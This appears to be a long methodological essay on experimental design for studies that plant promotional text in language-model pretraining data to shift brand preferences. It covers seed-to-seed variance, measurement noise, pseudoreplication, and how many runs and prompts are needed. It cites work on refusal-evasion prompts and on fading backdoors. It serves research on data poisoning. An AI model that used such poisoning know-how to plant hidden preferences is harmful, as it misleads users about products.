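Seeds affect some predictions more than others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. For each position in the text, they took the probabilities that two runs gave to every possible next token and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

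KL = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the two runs' probabilities, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the runs make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

The runs became more alike at first, while they were learning how common each word is. From about step 256 to step 2,000, as they began to use context, they became less alike, even though each was getting better at predicting the text. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again. Runs of the smallest models never did, and ended training about as different from each other as they had been at the start.

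The runs also differed more on infrequent next tokens than on common ones, and more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as "the" and "of". For infrequent tokens, the runs were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Common words are often function words, so one pattern could have explained the other. Fehlauer and colleagues checked this with a regression that included both properties, which supported the main results.

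Brand names are nouns, and most are rare. The preference for a little-known brand may well vary more between seeds than the preference for a famous one, but the experiment doesn't show this. The KL divergence compares the runs' predictions for every possible next word, at a position where a rare word happened to come next. Many words are usually possible at such a position, and two runs can disagree about all of them. A preference score compares only two answers. If one run gives both Citroën and Renault twice the probability that another run does, the predictions differ but the preference is the same.

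Another part of the study used a measure closer to a preference score. The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and looked only at how each model split its probability between the two. The runs went through broadly the same phases of agreement and disagreement as before. So differences between seeds persist even with only two options, though the researchers did not sort these pairs by word rarity.

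Findings about rare tokens may not apply to rare brands for several other reasons. A brand name may consist of several common tokens, and "Apple" is a common word whether or not the text is about computers. Differences between seeds on individual prompts may cancel out in the average. Larger models may also agree more between seeds than the 410-million-parameter models, the largest in this range. However, the five seeds used at that size included seed 3, one of the two runs with loss spikes, which may have made these models look less consistent than they usually are.

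Planted text makes a rare brand less rare, so poisoned runs might agree with each other more than clean runs do. They might instead agree less, if the timing of the planted documents affects how much each run learns from them. A team should therefore estimate the spread separately for clean and poisoned runs rather than assume that the clean figure applies at every dose, and should not use a famous pair of brands to estimate the noise for an obscure one.

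### After post-training

All the figures so far describe pretrained models. If developers give several pretrained models the same post-training, the differences between them might fade.

Chang and colleagues tested this with refusals of harmful requests. They took 75 models from DataDecide, covering 25 corpora and three pretraining seeds, and trained two copies of each with the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO but different post-training seeds. They gave the resulting 150 models 3,212 prompts designed to get around refusals, sampled 20 responses per prompt from each model, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. They then calculated how closely these rates matched between models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

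| Two models with... | Correlation of their rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different corpora and different pretraining seeds | 0.779 |

Repeating the post-training hardly changed which prompts a model refused, but repeating the pretraining on the same corpus changed this almost as much as switching to another corpus. The gap between the first two rows was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and about the same when the researchers replaced the safety data used in post-training.

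Reusing a pretraining seed did little to reproduce a model's behaviour. On one corpus, the correlation between runs was 0.844 with the same seed and 0.814 with different seeds. Runs that shared only their initial weights, or only their data order, were no more alike than runs that shared neither. Giving a clean run and a poisoned run the same seed therefore doesn't make them closely comparable, and the planted text would change the course of training in any case.

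Results for small groups of prompts were especially unreliable. The researchers compared success rates between styles of prompt, with 5 to 24 prompts per style. When one style led another by 10 to 20 percentage points in one model, the order reversed 25% of the time in a model from another pretraining run on the same corpus, but only 2% of the time in a model post-trained with a new seed. A poisoning study that used one run to rank questions or brands by how far they shifted would face a similar problem.

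The average over all prompts is closer to a preference score, and the corpus mattered more for this measure. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Even so, a single model's average had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of the average for its corpus. Random sampling of responses explains very little of this error, since with 64,240 responses per model it would contribute at most about 0.2 points.

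The average rates of the 25 corpora had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the noise in one model was about as large as the differences between corpora. When the researchers compared two corpora using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per corpus. Using three pretraining runs per corpus reduced the standard error to 1.99 points. A dose–response study with one run per dose makes the same kind of comparison, but its corpora differ only in the amount of planted text, so the true differences may be smaller.

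If the 32% and 19% apply to the 3.44 points, pretraining contributes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and post-training about 2.1. Repeating post-training takes about 30 hours on one H200 chip per model, compared with about 745 for pretraining, but repeating only post-training would not reduce the 2.7 points from pretraining. The split could also differ for preferences, because models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, whereas a planted preference comes from pretraining.

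In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to choose a higher number after seeing a high number in the question. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three fine-tuning seeds per combination. Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared an instruction dataset. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

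This supports the view that pretraining has effects that fine-tuning doesn't remove, but it provides little evidence about differences between pretraining seeds. The study has only one pretraining run each of OLMo and T5, which differ in design, size and training data. Any of those differences could explain why the models formed two groups. Chang and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence about seeds because it compares several pretraining runs on the same corpus.

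In the cognitive-bias study, bias scores varied slightly more between fine-tuning seeds than MMLU scores did, and for some biases one seed gave a score near zero while another gave a much higher one. Itzhak and colleagues averaged the scores over the three seeds and compared them with the scores of the original developers' fine-tuned models. The correlation across biases was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They conclude that averaging largely recovers the original pattern, which seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.49 means that the two sets of scores share about a quarter of their variance. Some of the mismatch may come from their fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

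Post-training can also shrink the shift, as it did in Graf and colleagues' largest model. If the shift shrinks but the spread between runs stays at a few points, a study of the post-trained model needs far more runs than a study of the pretrained model.

### What to assume for a preference score

None of these studies measures brand preferences or opinions across many pretraining seeds of a large model. The best evidence comes from related behaviours, which all differ from brand preference. Knowledge tests have correct answers, which keep results similar across runs. The gender-bias tests may be too weak to show how much of the spread in their results is real. Refusals depend heavily on post-training.

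A team could fill much of this gap without pretraining anything. DataDecide includes 75 models with 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each of 25 corpora. The corpora mention brands at different rates, so the team would need to measure the spread among the three seeds within each corpus. If that spread is similar across corpora, combining all 25 would give the standard deviation to within roughly 25%. Chang and colleagues have also released their post-trained versions, two for each pretraining run, so the team could ask the same questions before and after post-training. Running a few thousand prompts through these models takes very little compute compared with pretraining them.

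Until someone does this, a between-run standard deviation of 2 points is a reasonable assumption for a pretrained model evaluated on a long test. For a post-trained model, 3.5 points is safer because it is close to what Chang and colleagues found for refusals. In the earlier example, with five clean and five poisoned runs and a true shift of 3 points, raising the standard deviation from 2 points to 3.5 would cut power from about 55% to about 23%.

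## Separating training noise from measurement noise

A between-run standard deviation of 2 or 3.5 points is only a planning assumption. Once a team has trained several models, it can estimate the standard deviation from their scores. But those scores also contain measurement noise, because the team used a limited set of prompts and sampled a limited number of answers. The team needs to separate this measurement noise from the variation between training runs, because using more prompts reduces only the measurement noise.

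### What one score contains

Suppose the model from one poisoned training run answers a prompt about Citroën and Renault five times and picks Citroën, the promoted brand, three times. Its score on that prompt is 60%. A simple statistical model treats the score as a sum of parts, shown here with invented values.

| Part | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 50 | Average clean score over all seeds, entity pairs and prompts |
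| Dose | +3 | Average effect of the planted text |
| Run | −2 | This seed produced a model that favours promoted brands slightly less |
| Entity pair | +2 | Models tend to prefer Citroën to Renault |
| Prompt | +10 | This question suits Citroën |
| Interactions | +5 | Effects of particular combinations, such as this run with this prompt |
| Sampling error | −8 | The model picks Citroën 68% of the time, but did so in only 3 of 5 answers |

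Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Planted text about reliability may move answers to reliability questions more than answers about price, which is an interaction between dose and prompt. One run may favour Citroën but not Boeing, which is an interaction between run and entity pair. A study with a single pair can't separate the run-by-pair interaction from the run effect, so its between-run standard deviation includes both.

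### The variance of an average

If the parts are independent, their variances add, and averaging *n* independent values divides their variance by *n*. Suppose R runs at one dose all answer the same P prompts about one entity pair, S times each. Their average score then involves R run effects, P prompt effects, R × P combinations of run and prompt, and R × P × S sampled answers. Its variance is

σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(run × prompt)/(R × P) + σ²(answer)/(R × P × S),

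where each σ is the standard deviation of that part.

The shift has a different formula. If an equal number of clean runs answer the same prompts, the prompt effects cancel, because a question that suits Citroën raises both scores. Only differences in how far the planted text moves each prompt remain. The variance of the shift is

2σ²(run)/R + σ²(dose × prompt)/P + 2σ²(run × prompt)/(R × P) + 2σ²(answer)/(R × P × S),

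where σ(dose × prompt) is the standard deviation of the true shift across prompts.

The next table assumes standard deviations of 3 points for runs, 25 for prompts, 15 for combinations of run and prompt, 40 for single answers and 10 for the shift across prompts. The value for single answers is large because each answer scores either 0% or 100%. The middle columns split the variance of one dose's average, and the last two give standard errors in points.

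| Runs per dose, prompts, answers | Run | Prompt | Run × prompt | Answer | Standard error, dose average | Standard error, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 200, 5 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 3, 200, 50 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 3, 2,000, 5 | 3.00 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 12, 200, 5 | 0.75 | 3.13 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Sampling ten times as many answers changes little. Using ten times as many prompts makes the dose's average much more precise, but makes the estimated shift only slightly more precise, because the prompt effects already cancel when the shift is calculated. Training four times as many runs nearly halves the standard error of the shift.

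With three runs per dose and a between-run standard deviation of 3 points, variation between runs alone gives each dose's average a standard error of 3/√3, or 1.7 points. Adding prompts about that pair cannot bring the standard error below this limit. For the shift between two doses, the limit is 2.4 points.

Similarly, lengthening a test has limited benefit in practice. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied how much benchmark scores vary between successive checkpoints near the end of training. Adding questions reduced this noise at first, but on some benchmarks the gains diminished after about 1,000 questions. A random sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test, gave less noisy scores than a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model.

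Adding entity pairs can lower the limit, because it averages out each run's bias toward a particular brand. Suppose the between-run standard deviation is 3 points for one pair, and the correlation between pairs across runs is 0.2. With ten pairs per run, the standard deviation of their average falls to 1.6 points, and three runs give a standard error of 0.9 points. But if the total amount of planted text stays the same, each pair receives a tenth of it, so the shift may shrink as well.

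Sampling error matters most on short tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figures probably describe ranges, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. All of this variation was measurement noise, since the models' weights never changed. When a paper reports results over 20 seeds, readers should check whether its authors trained 20 models or sampled answers from one model 20 times.

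### Why 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 tests of the dose

Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units. If a farmer fertilises one field and leaves another alone, measuring 1,000 plants in each compares the two fields precisely, but it doesn't give 1,000 tests of the fertiliser, because the fields may also differ in soil or drainage. In a poisoning study, each training run corresponds to a field, and the prompts used to evaluate it correspond to the plants.

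The formula shows how much information is lost by putting every prompt to the same run. This example uses the same standard deviations, with five answers per prompt and a comparison in which the prompt effects cancel. The average of 1,000 prompts put to one run has a variance of 9 + 225/1,000 + 1,600/5,000, or about 9.5. If the team could put each prompt to a separately trained model, it would need only 58 prompts to reach the same variance. Putting 10,000 prompts to the single run would be equivalent to putting only 61 prompts to separately trained models.

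The same mistake can arise without any prompts, when researchers count ten late checkpoints of one run, or ten post-trained copies of one pretrained model, as ten independent runs. Chang and colleagues found that such post-trained copies behave almost identically across prompts.

The simplest way to avoid pseudoreplication is to average each run's answers into one score, then compare the run scores. A study with three clean and three poisoned runs then has six data points, however many prompts it used. In an ordinary t-test on those six scores, the shift must exceed 2.78 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

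### When prompts and entity pairs count as a sample

The right standard error depends on how widely the team wants to generalise. If the claim covers only the 200 prompts in the test, the prompts are fixed, and the terms for prompts and for dose × prompt drop out of the formulas. Both terms stay in if the claim covers everything users might ask about the two brands, because the prompts are then a sample. Runs almost always count as a sample, because the claim is rarely limited to the particular seeds used.

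This choice mattered in an analysis by Sellam and colleagues, who tried to reduce gender bias in BERT by training on text with swapped pronouns. They either continued training existing models or trained new ones from scratch. For 25 models per method, they measured the correlation between each model's bias across 60 occupations and real employment statistics. The average correlation was 0.256 with continued training and 0.192 with training from scratch.

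| What the analysis treated as a sample | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. Sellam and colleagues warn that ignoring either source of randomness can lead to overconfident conclusions. The first row would still be appropriate for a claim about only those 60 occupations, but few readers would understand "reduces gender bias" so narrowly.

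The same issue applies to entity pairs, which are far fewer. Graf and colleagues used three pairs, which is enough for a claim about those six companies. Suppose the true shift varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 points. For a claim about brands in general, using three pairs would then contribute 4/√3, or 2.3 points, to the standard error, and more runs would not reduce that contribution. A team with few pairs should therefore report a separate result for each and limit its claim to those pairs.

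Prompts can also form groups. If a team writes ten paraphrases of each of 20 questions, it has 200 prompts but only 20 independent questions. When it treats the prompts as a sample, it should keep all the paraphrases of a question together.

### Estimating each part

A team can estimate the between-run standard deviation by subtracting the variance due to measurement noise from the observed variance of the run averages. Suppose five clean runs have average scores with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, or a variance of 10.2. Each run answered the same 200 prompts five times, so the average effect of the prompts is the same for every run and adds nothing to this variance. Measurement noise adds only the run × prompt term (225/200) and the answer term (1,600/1,000), which total about 2.7. Subtracting this leaves 7.5, so the estimated between-run standard deviation is about 2.7 points.

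A mixed-effects model estimates all the parts at once. It treats the dose as a fixed effect, meaning a quantity to estimate directly, and treats runs and prompts as random effects, meaning draws from a population whose spread it estimates. In the notation of the statistics package lme4, a comparison of clean and poisoned runs could be

`score ~ dose + (1 | run) + (1 + dose | prompt)`

with one score for each prompt in each run. The term `(1 | run)` allows every run its own average, and `(1 + dose | prompt)` allows every prompt its own clean score and its own shift. What remains is the run × prompt interaction plus sampling error. The team can separate those two only if it records several answers per prompt. It must also give every run a unique label. If it calls both the first clean run and the first poisoned run "run 1", the software will treat them as the same model.

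When each row of data is a single choice between two brands, a logistic version of the model is more suitable. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities. Near a score of 50%, a between-run standard deviation of 0.12 in log-odds corresponds to 3 percentage points.

With few runs, either method can estimate the between-run variance as zero when it isn't. In the example above, if the true between-run standard deviation were 3 points but the team had only three runs, the averages would be closer together than expected from measurement noise alone about 21% of the time. Subtraction then gives a negative variance, and software usually reports zero. If the team accepts that figure, it will again be treating the prompts as independent tests of the dose when it calculates standard errors. Using a value from earlier studies would be safer.

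Sellam and colleagues developed another method, the multi-bootstrap, which doesn't assume a bell curve. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. For a study of planted text, it works as follows:

1. Arrange the scores in two tables, one for clean runs and one for poisoned runs, with a row for each prompt and a column for each run.
2. Draw as many prompts as the study used, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both tables.
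3. Draw whole runs with replacement in the same way, separately for each table.
4. Average the selected scores in each table and subtract the clean average from the poisoned one.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error of the shift.

Drawing whole runs keeps all the answers from one model together, which prevents pseudoreplication. The team skips step 2 if the prompts are fixed. If the team is making a claim about brands in general, it draws whole entity pairs along with their prompts.

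When a study starts a clean and a poisoned version from the same pretrained model, the team should draw the two versions together, because they share that model's peculiarities. If each pretrained model has several post-trained copies, Sellam and colleagues average over the copies within each draw. To check whether pretraining mattered, they also trained five versions of a small added component on each of their 25 BERT models and averaged each model's five bias scores. Those averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of random groups of five scores, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

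The proof behind the multi-bootstrap assumes many runs and many prompts. With three runs and negligible measurement noise, its usual 95% interval for a dose's average extends from the lowest run to the highest. If scores are as likely to fall above the true average as below it, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time. The method also counts the run × prompt and sampling noise between two and three times, but this matters little when there are enough prompts to make that noise small. With three to five runs, a t-test on run averages is more reliable.

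### How little a few runs show about the spread

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is itself a very rough estimate. If run scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value extends from

s × √((n − 1)/χ²(0.975)) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²(0.025)),

where s is the standard deviation of n runs and the two χ² values are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information about the spread, and one is lost in estimating the average.

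| Runs | Interval as a multiple of the estimate | Interval if the estimate is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.6 to 18.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

In an August 2026 experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Three seeds gave average scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and they report an interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

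They compare this with a sampling error of ±3.4 points from the choice of 1,000 test questions, and conclude that training variance was roughly twice as large. That ratio fits the 7.7-point range between the best and worst runs, but a range and a margin of error aren't directly comparable. If the 3.4 points are a 95% margin, as their size suggests, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is then about 2.5 times as large, and the variance more than six times. Some of that deviation may be measurement noise, but subtracting the full sampling variance would lower it only to about 4.0 points.

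One run accounts for most of the spread, which is the larger problem. It scored 35.6% on logic questions, against 56.2% and 54.0% for the other two, and it left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3%. Yet all three runs consistently reasoned in Greek. The seed therefore affected some outcomes of the same training much more than others, so a team shouldn't use the variation in its models' accuracy to estimate the noise in a preference score.

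### Pooling runs across doses

Researchers with three runs at each of several doses can pool the standard deviations into one estimate by taking their root mean square. If the number of runs differs between doses, they weight each squared standard deviation by the number of runs minus one before averaging. Pooling three runs at each of eleven doses gives 22 degrees of freedom and narrows the 95% interval for the standard deviation to between 0.77 and 1.4 times the estimate, about as good as 23 runs at one dose.

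Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, pooled runs across model designs instead of doses. The study tested 16 combinations of five changes to a language model with about 51 million active parameters. Fifteen combinations had two runs each, with different seeds, and one had five runs. The five runs contributed four degrees of freedom, and each pair contributed one, with a variance equal to half the squared difference between its two losses. The pooled standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036 nats, the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms.

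Before the repeats, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the measured effects themselves, using a method that assumes most effects are close to zero. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats for each effect. An effect is the difference between the average of eight runs and the average of eight others, so its standard error should be half the standard deviation of a single run. The estimate therefore implies a between-run standard deviation of about 0.020 nats, nearly six times the value from repeated runs. The method overestimated the noise because it counted many real effects as noise. With the larger estimate, only three of the five changes had a detectable effect on their own. With the estimate from the repeats, a fourth was detectable, as were several interactions.

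A team with one run per dose can fit a curve and treat the scatter around it as noise, but this assumes that the curve has the right shape. If the shape is wrong, real effects of dose inflate the noise estimate. A very flexible curve can pass close to every point and make the noise look negligible.

Sengupta's pooled figure also depends on the assumptions that every combination has the same spread and that errors are independent. Two seeds are too few to test either assumption, and the errors may be correlated because models that shared a seed trained on identical batches.

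Equal spread is less plausible in a dose–response study. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) post-trained models on survey answers typical of two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and measured how often each model sided with that group, which is close to a dose–response study of preferences. They repeated all five post-training sequences with two additional seeds, which changed only the post-training, and reported the standard deviation across seeds. Pooling such results over the eleven proportions would assume the same spread at each.

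In one series, the models' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. Scores near either limit have much less room to vary than scores in the middle. If the standard deviation were 1 point at six outer proportions and 8 points at five central ones, the pooled estimate would be 5.4 points, which is more than five times too large at the ends and about a third too small in the middle, where the curve is likely to be steepest.

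A statistical test is unlikely to reveal a difference in spread between doses when each dose has only a few runs. With three runs at each of two doses, a standard test at the 5% level detects a difference only if one standard deviation is more than six times the other. It is more useful to plot every run and see whether the spread changes with the dose or the average score. If it does, the team can limit pooling to similar doses or analyse the scores in log-odds, which often makes the spread more even. Pooling also fails if the model learns the planted preference in some runs but not in others, because a single standard deviation then describes neither group of runs.

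### Late checkpoints as a substitute for seeds

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training, so measuring the variation among the last few takes almost no extra compute. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this could replace repeated runs. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared the spread between runs with the spread among late checkpoints, dividing both by the average score. The two were closely related across benchmarks. A linear fit between them accounted for 82% of the variation when runs differed in initial weights (R² = 0.82) and 86% when they differed in data order (R² = 0.86).

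A high R² shows that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tend to have noisy seeds, but not that the two kinds of noise are equally large. If the standard deviation between seeds were always exactly three times that between checkpoints, R² would still be 1. Heineman and colleagues also averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before comparing seeds, so their figures for seed noise largely exclude the fluctuations between checkpoints, which also affect a run's final score.

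Late checkpoints from one run share its initial weights and almost all of its training history. If one run's scores for Citroën happen to be high, they will probably be high at all its late checkpoints, so the variation among those checkpoints won't show the difference from other runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for lasting differences between runs and 1 point for fluctuations between checkpoints within a run. A team that used the checkpoint figure would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points for the mean of three runs, when the true value is 1.8.

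If a planted preference fades during further training on clean data, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, the standard deviation across late checkpoints reflects the speed of the decline as well as random fluctuation.

Late checkpoints are still useful for choosing between versions of a preference test, because a version whose score varies widely within one run will probably also vary between seeds. Averaging the score over several late checkpoints can make each run's result more stable. When Heineman and colleagues did this for small and large models, the small models predicted which of two training datasets would give the better large model 71.3% of the time, up from 68.9%, on the average of 30 benchmarks. They note that averaging removes only one of many sources of noise. A poisoning study that averages checkpoints still needs several runs at each dose and should calculate the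 between-run standard deviation from the averaged scores.

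## How many runs, prompts and samples are needed

In a power calculation, the team first decides on the smallest shift worth detecting, then estimates the noise between runs and works out how many runs it needs at each dose. Finally, it chooses enough prompts and sampled answers to keep measurement noise small.

### The smallest shift worth detecting

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift a study aims to detect, so halving that shift quadruples the number of runs. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the highest dose moved the preference score by 19 points before post-training and by 2.7 points afterwards. If the between-run standard deviation is 3 points, detecting the first shift with 80% power takes two runs per arm, and detecting the second takes 21.

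The target effect size should be the smallest shift that would matter to whoever uses the result. Taking it from an earlier study's estimate is risky because published shifts tend to be too large. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe finding a plausible effect size from outside information as the hardest part of planning a study.

### A pilot for the noise

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Few teams can afford ten pretraining runs just for planning, but smaller pilots can be almost useless. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from their three runs that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power, and about 40 for 3.2 points, neither of which they could afford. Their confidence interval for the standard deviation was very wide, and using its limits in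 the same formula gives anything from 3 to about 400 seeds for the larger difference.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured how much the fairness scores of speech models vary between seeds. It used six runs and describes its estimates of how many seeds are needed as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Those estimates changed by more than a factor of two when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours of speech. A pilot on a smaller model or corpus may therefore give the wrong number of seeds for the main study.

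One precaution is to plan with a standard deviation that is probably too high. If five pilot runs give an estimate of 3 points, the true value is below 4.7 with 80% confidence. Planning for 4.7 means that detecting a 3-point shift would take about 40 runs per arm instead of 17. With ten pilot runs and the same estimate, the 80% limit is 3.9 points and the requirement is about 28 runs per arm. The pilot's clean runs can serve as controls in the main study if the recipe stays the same.

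### Runs per dose

For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs per arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of run scores and Δ is the target shift. The 2 is there because both arms are noisy. The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

The formula assumes that the team knows σ, but the team usually has to estimate it from the same few runs. The test must then use the t distribution, so a larger shift is needed for significance. Adding one run per arm corrects for this well when the formula gives about ten or more runs per arm. For smaller studies, the team should calculate power directly from the t distribution, as in the last three columns of the table.

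| Shift to detect | Formula, SD 3 | t distribution, SD 2 | t distribution, SD 3 | t distribution, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 142 | 64 | 143 | 194 |
| 2 points | 36 | 17 | 37 | 50 |
| 3 points | 16 | 9 | 17 | 23 |
| 4 points | 9 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 points | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 points | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

All these figures are runs per arm, given enough prompts to make measurement noise negligible. A team limited to a fixed number of runs can use the same calculation to find its minimum detectable shift.

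| Runs per arm | In standard deviations | SD 2 | SD 3 | SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Three seeds per dose is a common choice. But if the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, three seeds give 80% power only for shifts of about 9 points or more, and a study will probably miss a shift under about 6 points. Three seeds are enough for very large effects. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods with three seeds each, and the averages differed by 7 to 12 standard deviations on four measures. Even so, the p-values were only between 0.003 and 0.008, because three runs give an imprecise estimate of the spread.

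Ignoring the t correction can make a small study seem to have much more power than it does. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents with and without memory to find an object in a grid world, with 30 seeds for each type. The uncorrected formula gives 43 pairs of runs to detect a gap of 5 points in success rate, 11 pairs for 10 points, and 3 pairs for 20 points. The first two figures are roughly right, but a t-test on three pairs would have only about 38% power to detect a 20-point gap with that much noise. Reaching 80% would take five pairs.

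### Prompts, and how to divide the budget

Measurement noise adds to the variance of every run's score. On a test with one yes-or-no result per prompt, a score near 50% has a standard error of 50/√P points, where P is the number of prompts. The last column below gives the runs per arm needed to detect a 3-point shift when the between-run standard deviation is 3 points.

| Prompts | Standard error of one run's score | Runs per arm |
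|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 235 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 18 |

The figures in the table are for runs that each use their own random prompts. If every run uses the same prompts, differences between prompts partly cancel. With the invented noise values from the previous section, the variance that each prompt adds falls from 2,500 to 1,825, and the number of runs needed with 1,000 prompts falls from 22 to 20.

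The best division of a budget depends on how expensive a run is compared with a prompt. If σ(run) is the between-run standard deviation and σ(prompt) is the noise that remains in one prompt's result, the most precise design for a given cost uses

P = σ(prompt)/σ(run) × √(cost of a run / cost of a prompt)

prompts per run. Suppose the noise per prompt is 43 points (the square root of 1,825), the between-run standard deviation is 3, and training a run costs as much as testing 10,000 prompts. The best number is then about 1,400 prompts. With a budget of 20 runs' worth of compute per arm, using either 200 or 10,000 prompts instead would raise the variance of the arm's average by more than half. The small test is too noisy, and the large one uses up half the budget.

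Pretraining runs are usually much more expensive than that. If a run costs as much as a million prompts, the formula gives about 14,000 prompts, which is probably more good questions about two brands than anyone could write. A simpler rule is to add prompts until measurement noise is about a tenth of the between-run variance, then spend the rest of the budget on runs. In this example, the rule gives about 2,000 prompts.

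Reveron-Fonseca shows that the number of seeds and tests needed depends heavily on the outcome measured. When the outcome was success rate, testing each agent three times instead of once reduced the seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from training. When the outcome was a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task, 76% of the variation was evaluation noise, and three tests reduced the seeds needed for a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. A poisoning study that converts each model's preference score to "shifted" or "not shifted" may waste information in the same way.

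More runs also can't make up for too few prompts when the claim covers prompts outside the test. If the true shift varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error with 20 prompts is at least 2.2 points, regardless of the number of runs.

### Sampled answers

When models write their answers, the team also has to decide how many times to use each prompt. For a fixed number of answers, using more prompts once each is better than repeating fewer prompts. With the same noise values, 1,000 prompts used once each add 1.8 to the variance of a run's score, while 200 prompts used five times each add 2.7. Repeating prompts makes sense when good prompts are scarce or when the team wants to separate sampling error from other noise.

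Repeating a single prompt a few times is much worse. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated studies that give one model the same prompt under two conditions and compare the number of brands named in the answers. The effect size was Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random answer from one condition names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it names fewer. By convention, a delta of 0.474 or more is large.

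| Effect (Cliff's delta) | Power with 5 answers per condition | Answers per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (0.33) | 5–12% | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 15–23% | 15–25 |
| Very large (0.60) | 28–37% | 10–15 |

Five repetitions are common in audits of brand recommendations, including several by Żatuchin's group. Power was somewhat higher with real data. In random subsets of 100 rounds of a political questionnaire put to ChatGPT, median power for large effects was 43% with five answers and reached 80% with ten. Those comparisons included effects well above the 0.474 threshold, which may explain the higher power.

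The first version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of repetitions. Żatuchin later withdrew them because the calculation had used synthetic data, and now recommends using a pilot to choose the number. No single number works for every comparison. In the corrected results, one or two answers per question were enough to tell 250 different questions apart by how many brands they produced, but the data for five versions of one gift question were too noisy to determine how many answers were needed.

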